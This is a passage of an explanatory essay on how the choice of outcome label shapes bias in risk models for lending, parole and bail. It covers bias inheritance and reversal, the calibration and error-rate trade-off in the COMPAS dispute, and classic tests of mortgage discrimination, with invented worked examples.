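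A builder can measure how Z relates to arrests but usually not how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined why this matters using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had records of rearrests but had to simulate crimes. The smaller model was better when they assumed that people arrested in those areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the larger model was better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to. A builder can learn from this test what they would have to believe to justify using location, but not whether that belief is true.

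Their other case, from health care, includes a measure of the true outcome. Health systems use risk models to find the patients who most need extra care, but often train the models to predict medical costs. A model with 150 features, including past costs and demographics, found fewer high-need patients than one with 128 features that covered only current health. The smaller model also selected more Black patients, who often have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. The data were partly synthetic to protect privacy but were designed to resemble the originals.

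The same problem could affect the New York parole models, which included race to adjust for biased policing in the men's past records. If police also arrest Black parolees more readily after release, a model trained on arrests may instead use race to raise those parolees' predicted risk. In that study, however, including race made little difference.

### Default, profit and the borrower's welfare

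For a lender, default is easy to record, but it measures neither how much a loan earns nor whether it helps the borrower. Consider three invented customers of a high-cost lender, each of whom borrows £300:

| Customer | Early default? | Lender's long-run profit | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a car, repays in four months and never returns | No | £150 | Keeps a job |
| Defaults early, catches up and keeps borrowing for two years | Yes | £700 | Struggles to pay rent |
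| Pays for four months, then stops | No | −£50 | Has a worse credit record |

A model trained on early default would rank the first and third customers highest, while one trained on profit would rank the second highest. A lender that cared most about its customers' welfare would choose the first.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a UK lender whose loan examiners had a reason to focus on early default. The examiners decided whether to approve first-time applicants, and their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. About 10% of examiners left each month, so paying them for long-run results would have been difficult.

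Because the lender assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the profit from borderline applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If the examiners chose applicants for long-run profit and treated groups equally, borderline applicants from every group would be equally profitable. Instead, among borderline applicants, immigrants brought in £570 more profit than native-born applicants, and older applicants £347 more than younger ones. Profit did not differ significantly between men and women.

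When Dobbie and colleagues used early default as the measure, the bias against immigrants and older people disappeared. The examiners' bonuses depended on early default, and they seem to have been good at predicting it. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit, so the examiners in effect held them to a higher standard. A model trained on early default or on the examiners' decisions would probably make the same mistake. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained on long-run profit would have earned the lender over 21% more per applicant and eliminated the bias.

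A model trained on profit would not necessarily have been better for borrowers. Interest rates averaged about 600%, and much of the profit came from customers who kept topping up their loans over the next one to two years. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. A model trained on profit would therefore favor people likely to keep borrowing, whether the loans helped them or trapped them in debt.

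To measure a loan's effect on borrowers' welfare, a lender needs to know how they would have done without it. In the South African experiment, borrowers did better than the control group even at about 200% interest, so a high interest rate alone doesn't prove that a loan is harmful. A lender without such evidence could at least leave revenue from repeated top-ups out of its profit label, so that the model isn't trained to favor people who can't stop borrowing.

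### Noisier credit records

Even with a perfect label, a model can be less accurate for one group because its features contain less information about them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used US credit records covering 50 million people and found that a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse, as measured by AUC, at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. For applicants refused a mortgage, they looked at whether they defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan.

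One cause of the gap in accuracy was thin credit files, which contain few accounts or only a short history. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Such differences in the files explained roughly half of the gap. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the smaller group more weight, made almost no difference.

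Noise can lead a lender to refuse good applicants even if it isn't prejudiced. Suppose the average applicant's true quality is 650 points and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 700 or more. An applicant scores 720. The less reliable the score, the closer the lender's best estimate should be to the average:

estimate = average + weight × (score − average)

With a fairly reliable score, the weight might be 0.8, so the estimate is 706 and the lender approves the applicant. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. The extra noise lowers the weight to about 0.45 and the estimate to 682, so the lender refuses an applicant with the same score. The lender doesn't need to know the applicant's race to do this, because it can see the thin file, which the refusal then helps to keep thin.

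Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise could reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. That would require better data, since a more advanced model can't recover information missing from the data.

The way defaults are recorded may also contribute to the gap in accuracy. Some lenders, including many payday lenders, don't report defaults to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, but the gap did not shrink. They also cite evidence that payment relief is more common among low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents, so records may miss more of these borrowers' financial trouble.

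### Checks on a label

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list five ways in which a label can fail to measure what decision-makers care about. Each suggests a question to ask before training a model:

| Problem | Question | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Does the record differ systematically from the real goal? | Arrest stands in for crime | Another label, such as violent arrests only |
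| Intervention effects | Did the decision itself change the outcome? | A high interest rate caused a default | Better data on interest rates, payment relief and supervision |
| Selective labels | Are outcomes missing for people who got a different decision? | Refused applicants have no repayment record | Better data, such as a random sample of loans |
| Selection bias | Did past decisions make some kinds of people rare in the data? | Few borrowers have low credit scores | Better data, or no model for those people |
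| Confounding | Did unrecorded facts affect both the decision and the outcome? | An underwriter saw a letter about a hospital bill | Better data on the reasons for decisions |

Changing the label mainly helps with the first problem. It does little about missing outcomes, because a man in prison has no record of violent arrests on parole either. If detection differs between groups by an unknown amount for every available label, the builder shouldn't train the model.

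Guerdan and colleagues also recommend testing a model against several related outcomes. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) shows why this is useful. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low-risk, rearrest was up to 6.5 percentage points more common for African Americans, but returns to custody did not differ by race. A builder could therefore reach different conclusions about the same people by choosing a different label. The comparison doesn't show which record is closer to the truth, since both depend on officials' decisions.

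A sensitivity analysis calculates how biased a label would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that 30% of Black parolees and 20% of white parolees have a new arrest, and none of the arrests are false. The two groups would have equal rates of offending if Black offenders were 1.5 times as likely as white offenders to be arrested. For drug offenses, the earlier figures suggest a ratio of nearly three, so unequal policing could explain the whole difference. For robbery and assault, Fogliato and colleagues found that white offenders were more likely to be arrested, so unequal policing probably could not explain the difference in the 16 states they studied.

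Guerdan and colleagues take another check, the "Oracle Test", from earlier work. The builder imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what problems would remain. A perfect forecast of arrests would still reflect unequal policing, and a parole board couldn't learn from it whether job training could prevent the next crime. If the board wouldn't rely on even a perfect forecast, making the real model more accurate won't solve the problem.

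## Working out whether past bias is copied or reversed

A prejudiced underwriter's refusals become decision labels in a lender's records, and they also determine whose repayment the lender sees. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) expresses the common view that a system will reproduce the bias in either case. Its example is a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, trained on the school's past admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had.

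That program learned from decisions. For models that learn from outcomes, Rambachan and Roth show that the saying "bias in, bias out" can be wrong. As the past decision-maker's bias against a group increases, the model may treat that group worse, which is the familiar result they call bias inheritance, or better, which they call bias reversal.

### Two groups of fifty

Split the 100 invented loan applications into two groups of 50, A and B. In each group, 40 people would repay. The underwriter approves 40 members of A, of whom 34 repay, and 25 members of B, of whom 23 repay. A model that knows only an applicant's group then makes these predictions:

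| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Bias against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40/50 = 80% | 25/50 = 50% | Inherited |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 34/40 = 85% | 23/25 = 92% | Reversed |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaults | 34/50 = 68% | 23/50 = 46% | Inherited |

The correct repayment rate is 80% for both groups, but neither repayment model predicts it. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of about 86%, so if it relies on the second model, it will lend to everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

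The reversal comes from what the underwriter knew. Suppose letters and phone calls, which the data leave out, let the underwriter sort each group like this:

| Underwriter's private view | Applicants in each group | Would repay | Approved in A? | Approved in B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25 | 23 (92%) | Yes | Yes |
| Fair | 15 | 11 (73%) | Yes | No |
| Weak | 10 | 6 (60%) | No | No |

The underwriter requires at least a 70% chance of repayment from members of A but 80% from members of B, so all of B's borrowers are strong applicants, while A's include some fair ones. The data don't record the stricter standard, so belonging to B looks like a sign of reliability.

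### Three theorems

Rambachan and Roth's model has three ingredients, and reversal needs all of them:

- Outcomes appear only after a particular decision, such as a loan or a police search (selective labels).
- The decision-maker holds one group to a different standard, whether out of dislike, because of some cost, or through a mistaken belief.
- The decision-maker uses unobservables that help predict the outcome.

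In their police example, officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones. In lending, prejudice raises the bar instead of lowering it, and the underwriter approves an applicant when:

E[Y|X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

The left side is the chance of repayment given the recorded facts X, the unobservables U and the group R, which is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The normal standard is c, and τ is the extra chance of repayment that the underwriter demands from group B. In the example, c is 0.70 and τ is 0.10. For police searches, the plus sign becomes a minus.

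Translated to loans, the three theorems describe what happens to predictions for group B as τ rises:

- **Repayment among approved applicants**, E[Y|X, R=1, S=1], rises or stays the same. This is bias reversal.
- **Approval**, E[S|X, R=1], falls or stays the same. This is bias inheritance.
- **Approval followed by repayment**, E[YS|X, R=1], falls or stays the same, which is inheritance again. YS is 1 only for someone who got a loan and repaid it, so this label counts every refused applicant as a default.

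Predictions for group A don't change in any of the three. Parole works like lending. If a board demands better prospects from one group, it will release only that group's safest members, and a model trained on their later crimes will make the whole group look safe.

The theorems compare one group's scores under more and less prejudiced decision-makers. They don't imply that the model will rate B above A. If members of B repaid much less often than members of A, for example because of lower incomes, a model could reverse the underwriter's bias and still give B lower scores.

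The proof of the first theorem is short. Among people with the same group and recorded facts, let μ be the true repayment rate, and let u be how far the underwriter's private information puts an applicant above or below it. The underwriter approves everyone whose u is at least c + τR − μ, so:

predicted repayment = μ + average u among people with u ≥ c + τR − μ

A higher τ removes the people with the lowest u from B's approved applicants, which can only raise the average u of those who remain. In the example, μ is 0.80. Raising τ from 70% to 80% lifts the average u among B's borrowers from 0.05 to 0.12, and the prediction from 85% to 92%. The other two theorems follow because fewer people qualify for loans when τ is higher, so fewer repay them.

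Rambachan and Roth also prove that a decision-maker's inconsistency doesn't prevent reversal, as long as the errors are random and follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

To test the theorems on real data, Rambachan and Roth used records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program. From 2008 to 2013, police recorded over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. Rambachan and Roth kept only the stops that led to a search, because a search shows whether someone was carrying contraband. They limited these to Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians and split them at random into two parts.

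They trained a model on the first part to predict contraband from the pedestrian's race, the officer's stated reason for the stop (such as a suspicious object), and other recorded facts such as age, build, time and place. They then used the model as a simulated officer on the second part. If the predicted chance of contraband was above a threshold, they kept the search, and otherwise they treated the pedestrian as never searched. They made the simulated officer biased by setting a lower threshold for Black pedestrians than for white ones. The officer always searched half of the people, but the share of searches that involved Black pedestrians varied from 80% to 95%.

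Finally, they removed the stated reasons from the data, making them unobservables, and trained a new model on each of the three labels. As the bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. The other two models, one trained on the decision to search and one on a label that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, placed more there.

The simulation shows that reversal can occur outside a simplified example, with data on real pedestrians and an ordinary logistic regression. But the researchers built the bias to match their theory, so the simulation can't show whether real officers discriminate in this way. It also starts with people officers had already chosen to search.

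Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, used the same program's records to train a model to predict weapon possession. They adjusted it to equalize error rates between groups among the people police had stopped. When they estimated its errors for the city's whole population, the model still disadvantaged the groups that police had targeted. This result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's, although the two sound opposed, because Kallus and Zhou compare groups at one level of bias, while Rambachan and Roth examine how one group's scores change as the bias grows.

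### Models that leave out the group

US lenders can't use race as a feature. In the two-group example, a model that isn't given the group again predicts 88% for everybody, so the difference between A and B disappears. Real models have other features, such as location, that partly reveal the group. If these features reveal it perfectly, the theorems still hold.

If the model's inputs reveal group membership only partly, the effect can go the other way. Suppose nearly everyone in group A lives in the suburbs and nearly everyone in group B lives in the city, but the borderline applicants from B whom a prejudiced underwriter refuses live in the suburbs. Refusing them raises the repayment rate among approved suburban borrowers. A model trained on those loans then predicts higher repayment for suburban applicants, which mostly benefits A.

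Inheritance has a direct test in lending. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, took about 2 million mortgage applications from 2018 and randomly changed some approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials. This roughly doubled the group's denial rate. Tenev then trained XGBoost on the altered decisions, without ethnicity as a feature:

| Source of the denial rate | Hispanic or Latino applicants | Other applicants |
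|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model trained on the biased decisions | 17.3% | 6.4% |

The model reproduced most of the added bias using credit score, debts, property details, county and similar facts. Some of the 17.3% may reflect ordinary differences in those facts, since a model with a single cut-off can widen an existing gap even when nobody has changed the labels. In another version, Tenev put the added denials in neighborhoods with the largest Hispanic populations. The model's data included the county but not the neighborhood, yet it still denied many of the applicants affected. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had designed a model to replicate earlier decisions, and such a model could copy a bias in this way without using race.

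Restricting a model's features may help keep it from copying past bias. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) trained models of past human evaluations on features taken from an explicit rubric. This reduced group disparities and improved the quality of the people selected. This approach can't help if the evaluators were biased in how they applied the rubric.

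### When reversal fails

Small changes to the two-group example remove the reversal:

| Version of the example | Predicted repayment, A | Predicted repayment, B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 92% |
| The underwriter has no private information | 80% | 80% |
| The lender wrongly records three of B's borrowers as defaults | 85% | 80% |
| The underwriter approves 40 members of B but can't tell good from bad | 85% | 80% |

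If loan officers knew nothing relevant to repayment beyond the recorded facts, approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay at the same rate. Holding group B to a stricter standard then doesn't change the group's score, so a model trained on repayment neither copies nor reverses the bias.

The third row shows label bias. The lender might give members of A a few extra weeks to pay but record members of B as in default. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome record is correct. This is a strong assumption for arrests and a safer one for contraband, although an officer can plant or ignore evidence.

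In the last row, the underwriter approves the same number from each group but has worse information about B, perhaps because its members have shorter credit histories. The 40 approved members of B are a random selection, and 32 of them repay. The model gives members of A a higher score because the underwriter chose better among them. This puts B at a disadvantage even though nobody held B to a stricter standard. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* that such differences in accuracy are a key feature of many selection problems.

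Real decision-makers can be both stricter toward a group and less accurate in judging it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate that discrimination by New York bail judges came partly from racial bias and partly from Black defendants' higher average risk and less precise risk signals. A builder who knows only that a group had a lower approval rate can't tell which of these effects will dominate.

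The third theorem describes a mistake that is easy to make, because a database may store a missing value for default or diagnosis as a zero. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the medical version, in which a patient who was never tested counts as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on these labels can amplify the difference. The error makes the less-tested group look healthy, so its members may miss out on treatment, whereas counting refused loan applicants as defaults makes them look like bad risks.

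### Reversal is still an error

In the example, reversal leads the lender to approve all 50 members of B. Forty repay and ten default, so the lender loses $20,000, and the ten who default are also worse off. Lending to all of B doesn't undo the earlier harm, because the new borrowers may not be the people the underwriter turned away. The lender also refuses members of A because of a seven-point difference that doesn't exist.

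Bias in police searches makes predictions about the targeted group more accurate. An officer who searches every Black pedestrian finds out how many carry contraband, while searching white pedestrians selectively makes them look riskier than they are. Prejudiced lending has the opposite effect, because the more selective an underwriter is with group B, the more the model overestimates how likely its members are to repay.

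Rambachan and Roth argue that if a model trained on a biased decision-maker's outcomes is unfair to a group, one trained on a less biased decision-maker's outcomes would be harsher on that group and so even more unfair. They don't claim that a reversed model is fair. A lender can't use their argument to defend a model, because the argument depends on the three ingredients and doesn't establish how far the reversal goes.

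Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, works out which label earns more from the disadvantaged group. In Jin's model, the firm treats each score as the applicant's chance of success and accepts anyone above the break-even point. The calculation for B looks like this:

| Underwriter's treatment of B | Score from the outcome model | Lender's profit | Score from the decision model | Lender's profit |
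|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: approves 25 | 92%, so lend to all | −$20,000 | 50%, so lend to none | $0 |
| Very lenient: approves all 50 | 80%, so lend to none | $0 | 100%, so lend to all | −$20,000 |

Jin proves that, if accepting everyone would lose money and a further mild condition holds, training on past decisions and training on outcomes are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Above that level, copying the decisions is more profitable. In the example, it is more profitable only because it rejects everyone in B, including the 40 people who would repay, so a lender that chose its label by profit could preserve the prejudice. Treating an approval rate as a chance of repayment is also crude, and a lender could choose a different cut-off for the decision model.

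Suppose the underwriter approved everyone in B, as in the "very lenient" row, under a program to expand lending in a neglected area. A decision model copies this favoritism and scores B at 100% and A at 80%, while an outcome model reverses it and scores B at 80% and A at 85%. The outcome model's score for B is correct this time, but its score for A is too high because the underwriter was still selective with A's applicants. A lender that retrained on repayment could therefore conclude that the program's borrowers were worse risks than its other applicants, even though the two groups were identical.

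### Evidence from New York's bail courts

Real bail decisions provide a test. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City to judges treating defendants differently when they were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. If reversal were strong enough, a model trained on released defendants would favor Black defendants.

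In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model to predict pretrial misconduct using data from 595,186 New York City cases, with race excluded. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

To make that comparison, they needed misconduct rates for all defendants, including those in jail. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers looked at how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The estimates for released defendants come from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*:

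| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released defendants only | 27% | 34% | 7 points |
| Estimate for all defendants | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9 points |

Looking only at released defendants makes both groups seem safer than they are, and Black defendants slightly more so. Reversal would shift the results in this direction, but the effect is only about two points, and differences in recorded facts may explain some of it.

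In the 2024 study, correcting for the missing outcomes reduced a simpler model's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed its racial gap, which came mainly from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which could result from biased policing or prosecution. Rambachan and Roth's model leaves out this kind of bias. Their theorem could still hold in New York, since it implies only that fairer judges would have produced a model even harsher on Black defendants. Nobody can test this directly, because the city's bail hearings can't be repeated with fairer judges.

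A model can also favor a disadvantaged group for reasons other than reversal. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers trained their own model on the platform's features and found that it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. A reversed model that includes race should predict correctly for people who got loans and go wrong for those who didn't. Here the errors were among people who got loans, and adding race and gender to the model corrected them, so the cause was the missing features, not a prejudiced underwriter's choice of whom to approve.

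## Testing the model for discrimination

A fairness test compares a model's mistakes across groups, and the label determines what counts as a mistake. In the previous section's example, the underwriter held group B to a stricter standard, although 40 of the 50 loan applicants in each group would have repaid. Suppose the lender tests two models on these applicants. The first copies the underwriter's decisions exactly. The second has the letters and phone calls in its data and approves every strong or fair applicant from either group.

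| Label used in the test | Mistake counted | Copy, A | Copy, B | Even-handed model, A | Even-handed model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past approvals | Approves someone the underwriter refused | 0 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 25 |
| Recorded repayment | Refuses someone who repaid | 0 of 34 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 34 | 0 of 23 |
| Repayment if everyone had received a loan | Refuses someone who would repay | 6 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

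When the models are tested against past approvals, the prejudiced copy makes no errors and the even-handed model looks biased, because the test measures agreement with the underwriter. Recorded repayment can't separate the two models, since it covers only people the underwriter approved. The last row shows the copy's bias, but a lender has those figures only if it has lent to some applicants the underwriter refused. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a model has equal error rates unless the lender states which label and which people it used in the test.

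### Calibration and equal error rates

A score is calibrated if, of the people given a 60% risk of arrest, 60% are arrested in every group, and likewise for every other score. Equal error rates are a different standard, which requires a cut-off between high and low risk. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the model marked high-risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it marked low-risk.

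In this invented example, a calibrated model gives each parolee a risk of either 60% or 20%. The groups have different base rates, meaning that arrest is more common in one than in the other:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high-risk (60%) | 75 people, 45 arrested | 25 people, 15 arrested |
| Marked low-risk (20%) | 25 people, 5 arrested | 75 people, 15 arrested |
| Base rate | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
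| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

Although the score is perfectly calibrated, a person who stays out of trouble is about four times as likely to be marked high-risk in group C as in group D.

Suppose the builder instead insists on a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. The model then marks 40 people in group C as high-risk, of whom 30 are arrested, and 32 in group D, of whom 18 are arrested. "High-risk" now means a 75% chance of arrest in group C and a 56% chance in group D.

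Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, shows that no adjustment can avoid this. Let p be the base rate and v the predictive value, which is the share of people marked high-risk who are arrested. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

The formula follows from counting. The model correctly marks a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group as high-risk. For each of these people, it wrongly marks an average of (1 − v)/v others as high-risk. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, which is the share of people who weren't arrested that the model marked as high-risk. If two groups have the same v and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model makes no false positives.

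In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores without a cut-off. A calibrated score can't have the same average in both groups both for people who go on to offend and for people who don't, unless the groups offend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, the commercial risk score that New York's parole board also used. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its methods article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treats scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk" and gives these results:

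| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who weren't arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who were arrested again were more likely to have been scored as low-risk. When only scores of 8 to 10 were counted as high-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

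Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. Its reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016), argued that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups and that the score ranked Black and white defendants about equally well. ProPublica's own analysis supports the claim about ranking, with 62.3% of pairs in the right order for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

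Both sides calculated correctly. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the score had had the same predictive value (61%) and the same false negative rate (37%) for both groups, matching the averages for all defendants, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The rest arises because COMPAS marked a larger share of future arrestees as higher-risk among Black defendants than among white defendants, and a score that identifies more future arrestees also produces more false positives.

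The base rates contain a mistake. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so it lacked two full years of data on the people scored last. It dropped those who had not been arrested again but kept those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, and the overall rate of new arrests falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But the predictive value, by the formula above, falls from 61% to about 52%, so little more than half of the people marked higher-risk were arrested again. This mistake in the outcome label therefore weakened the evidence for Northpointe's standard more than the evidence for ProPublica's.

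Both standards compare the model's predictions with the label, so errors in the label affect both. Someone rated high risk who commits a crime but is never caught counts as a false positive under ProPublica's test. The comparison of arrests with offenses showed that the chance of getting caught can differ by race.

The choice between the two standards is partly moral. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while error rates are more closely related to how people are treated. If that is right, a court that jails people has more reason than a statistician to care about false positives. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on the mix of people in a group as well as on how the system treats each of them.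 In the example, suppose police start bringing in 50 more members of group C for trivial reasons, and the model correctly marks them all as low-risk. The group's false positive rate drops from 60% to 30%, although nobody who was marked high-risk before is better off. This is a serious problem with using equal error rates as a target, but the rates are still worth reporting because they show what share of the harmless people in each group the model wrongly marks as high-risk.

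### Mayson's mirror

Sandra Mayson, a law professor, thinks much of this argument is about the wrong thing. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she compares prediction to a mirror. A forecast assumes that past patterns will continue. If Black people were arrested at higher rates in the past, an accurate forecast of future arrest will be higher for them, whether a program or a judge makes it.

On this view, the three usual remedies all fail. Removing race and everything related to it can't eliminate the gap without ruining the forecast. Equalizing the results across races means ranking people within their own racial group and giving up on measuring each person's risk. Judges also base their predictions on an unequal past, but less precisely, so going back to them makes the inequality harder to see. Mayson would start with the choice of which event to predict. If the concern is serious crime and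 no records measure it fairly, nobody should predict it or substitute "any arrest" just because arrests are easier to count. Where fair records do exist, the state should respond to high risk with support whenever it can.

One reply is Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal, which shows that a model can distort past patterns in an unexpected direction when past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) also reply, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, that changing the inputs can help, for the same reason that Laqueur and Copus gave for including race in their parole models. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one racial group than its students deserve, a model with race as an input will learn from the students' college grades to adjust for the difference. This works because the grades are a reasonably fair label, but arrests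 may not be.

Mayson's case against equalizing results also depends on how a board does it. Altering the risk estimates misinforms everyone who reads them. A board can avoid this by leaving the estimates alone and choosing different release thresholds, which would hardly have reduced the number of people released in the New York parole study. But such thresholds would treat people differently by race, which raises separate legal problems.

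Using risk scores to direct support is a good answer when the state is allocating job training or drug treatment. It helps a parole board less, because the board must decide whether to release someone. Institutions also don't always limit the scores to directing support. Louisiana's TIGER score was meant to direct prisoners to treatment, but the state later used it to bar prisoners from parole.

Even so, none of these replies changes the advice about the label, because resolving the dispute over error rates wouldn't fix a model that predicts the wrong event.

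### Two classic tests of lenders

Economists were testing human lenders for discrimination long before anyone audited a model, and their two main tests correspond to the two labels.

One test compares how often lenders deny similar applicants of different races. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) applied it to about 3,000 applications from 1990, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected dozens of extra facts, including credit histories. Lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and about 10% of white applicants. A regression that controlled for the other recorded facts left a gap of about eight percentage points, so those facts explained more than half of the difference.

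Critics found errors in the data and suggested that the study had left out relevant facts. If minority applicants more often had a weakness that the data didn't record, lenders would look more prejudiced than they were. Ross and Yinger (2002) reviewed these objections in *The Color of Credit* and concluded that none of them convincingly accounted for the gap. The test can also miss discrimination. If a lender uses a pointless rule that mostly excludes one group, and the regression controls for the fact the rule is based on, the race gap won't include the rule's effect.

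The other test compares defaults among approved borrowers. If lenders demand more from minority applicants, those who get loans should default less often than similar white borrowers. *Race, Redlining, and Residential Mortgage Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1994) found that Black borrowers with government-insured mortgages defaulted more often than white borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. The researchers took this as evidence against prejudice.

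That conclusion doesn't follow, because prejudice affects applicants near the cut-off, while the default rate is an average over everyone approved. Suppose a lender accepts a default risk of up to 14% from group A but only 10% from group B:

| Risk of default | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150, approved | 50, approved |
| 10% | 50, approved | 150, approved |
| 14% | 50, approved | 50, refused |
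| Average default rate among approved | 15 of 250, or 6% | 16 of 200, or 8% |

Group B has the higher default rate, so the test clears the lender or even suggests that it favors B. Yet the lender refuses 50 members of B whose risk it accepts in A. The averages differ because group A has more very safe applicants, who would get a loan under any standard. The comparison that matters is between the riskiest borrowers approved in each group, and there the rates are 14% for A and 10% for B. (Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to error rates has the same source.)

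Marginal borrowers are hard to identify in a real lender's files because the files don't record who only just qualified. Dobbie and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient loan examiners, but the result of such a comparison still depends on the label.

### Tracing a gap to its source

The denial test stops working altogether when a model makes the decisions. A model that doesn't use race gives the same answer to any two applicants with the same features. So a regression that controls for all of those features, and allows for how the model combines them, will find a race gap of exactly zero, even if the model learned its standards from prejudiced underwriters.

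An investigator can also examine a model in ways that are impossible with an underwriter. People may not know why they refused someone, or may lie about it. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that produced the screener from past data. Investigators can resubmit an application to the screener with one fact changed, as many times as they like, and can check the trainer's records to see which outcome the screener was trained to predict.

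An investigator can look for the source of a gap in approval rates. The builder may have chosen an outcome that puts one group at a disadvantage, left out facts that would have helped that group, or trained the model badly. If none of these explains the gap, it may come from real differences between the applicants, such as having attended worse schools. To check the choice of outcome, the investigator can retrain the model on a different one, such as repayment instead of approval, and measure how much the gap changes.

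These tests are impossible if the lender has discarded the material. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require builders to store every component of a model, including its training data. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The Earnest settlement's record-keeping terms come close to this for one lender. Their argument is persuasive about access to evidence, but less so about what the evidence can prove. Even a complete loan archive has no repayment outcomes for people who were refused, and someone must still decide which outcome it was fair to predict.

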